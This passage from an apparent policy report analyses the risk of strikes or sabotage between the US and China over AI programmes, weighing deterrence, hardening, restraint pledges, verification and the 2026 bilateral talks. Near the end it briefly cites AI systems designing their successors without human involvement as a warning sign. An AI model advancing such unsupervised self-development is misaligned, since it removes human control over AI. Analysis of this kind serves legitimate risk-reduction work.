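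The chain also omits wars that nobody planned. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one side seriously sabotages the other's AI programme by 2032, a 20 per cent chance that the victim then discovers it and knows whom to blame, and a 2 per cent chance that the victim would respond with a physical attack. Multiplying these gives another 0.12 per cent, nearly a third of the laggard's figure. A doctrine that encourages sabotage could increase this risk even if it reduced the risk of a planned strike. An article from the Lowy Institute also uses "preemption" for the race to deploy first, which is a separate danger and needs no strike.

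### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups. A government can make its programme harder to damage, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure the rival and reward it for not attacking. Protecting the programme lowers the rival's confidence that a strike would work. Threats of punishment are weakest against sabotage, because the victim may be unable to identify the attacker. Reassurance can reduce the rival's fear of losing and its preference for a strike.

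Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", relies mainly on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also invest in intelligence about AI progress, keep up with its rivals, and disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure to make it more resilient. Mazarr thinks this is enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment when one country gains complete dominance. He accepts that leaders who believe otherwise might still act rashly. His plan would be under the greatest strain if a recursion produced a sudden leap, though he says it has "shock absorbers" for such moments.

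Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which advises the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. In a September interview, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger blamed part of the danger on "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do. Better defences would help ease those fears even if they turned out to be exaggerated.

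Hendrycks and Khoja object to some kinds of protection, because a state that heavily defends its AI projects may look as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. In the chain, if hardening halves a rival's confidence that a strike would work, from 0.2 to 0.1, it lowers the risk of a strike as long as the rival's fear of a decisive lead less than doubles. Spreading ordinary commercial data centres over more regions would probably lower the risk, but moving one secret project into a mountain might raise it, as the suspicion around Iran's tunnels suggests.

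Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another country's independence. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave, or change who may use the most dangerous capabilities. They also discuss more speculative measures, such as systems that would automatically lose their power.

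Such promises are hard to believe because a state with overwhelming power may no longer care about consequences that would deter it today, and its next leaders may have different aims. This is Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form. But a promise does not have to convince a rival completely. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that America would get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that America would then use that power to destroy its rivals. Together these imply a 12.5 per cent chance of being destroyed. Measures that lower the third probability to 30 per cent reduce the overall chance to 7.5 per cent, which might be enough to make waiting better than attacking. Restraint works best while the first two probabilities are uncertain, so a government that wants to benefit from it should start early.

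Agreements to slow down require each side to check the other. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a government that cannot see what its own AI companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Domestic measures such as registers of computing power and audits of data centres can therefore help prevent attacks as well as accidents. RAND also finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because little time remains to punish a cheat. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control would work, since civilian and military AI look alike and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would use watermarks or separate hardware to make military systems recognisable.

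### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) treats this as a modest foundation for discussing restraint in other areas. After a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, a news report from that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury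 secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

A communication channel for incidents is most useful for preventing an unplanned war. On 26 September an intelligence report produced with the help of AI misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and wrongly stated that it carried material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the report was wrong, according to the analysis that Al Bayan summarises. A quick call to Beijing might have exposed the mistake sooner, though officials would have had to trust the answer.

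Talks have so far done less to reduce the fear of a decisive lead. Mazarr judges that China does not yet see the race as a rush towards one winning moment, as do Rendall and colleagues, and this is a good reason to keep that probability near 0.2 or below. An analyst should raise it if Chinese officials begin to describe second place as a threat to the state's survival, or if either country announces that AI systems are designing their successors without people. The analyst should lower it if the two governments agree on a way to check whether such a project has begun.
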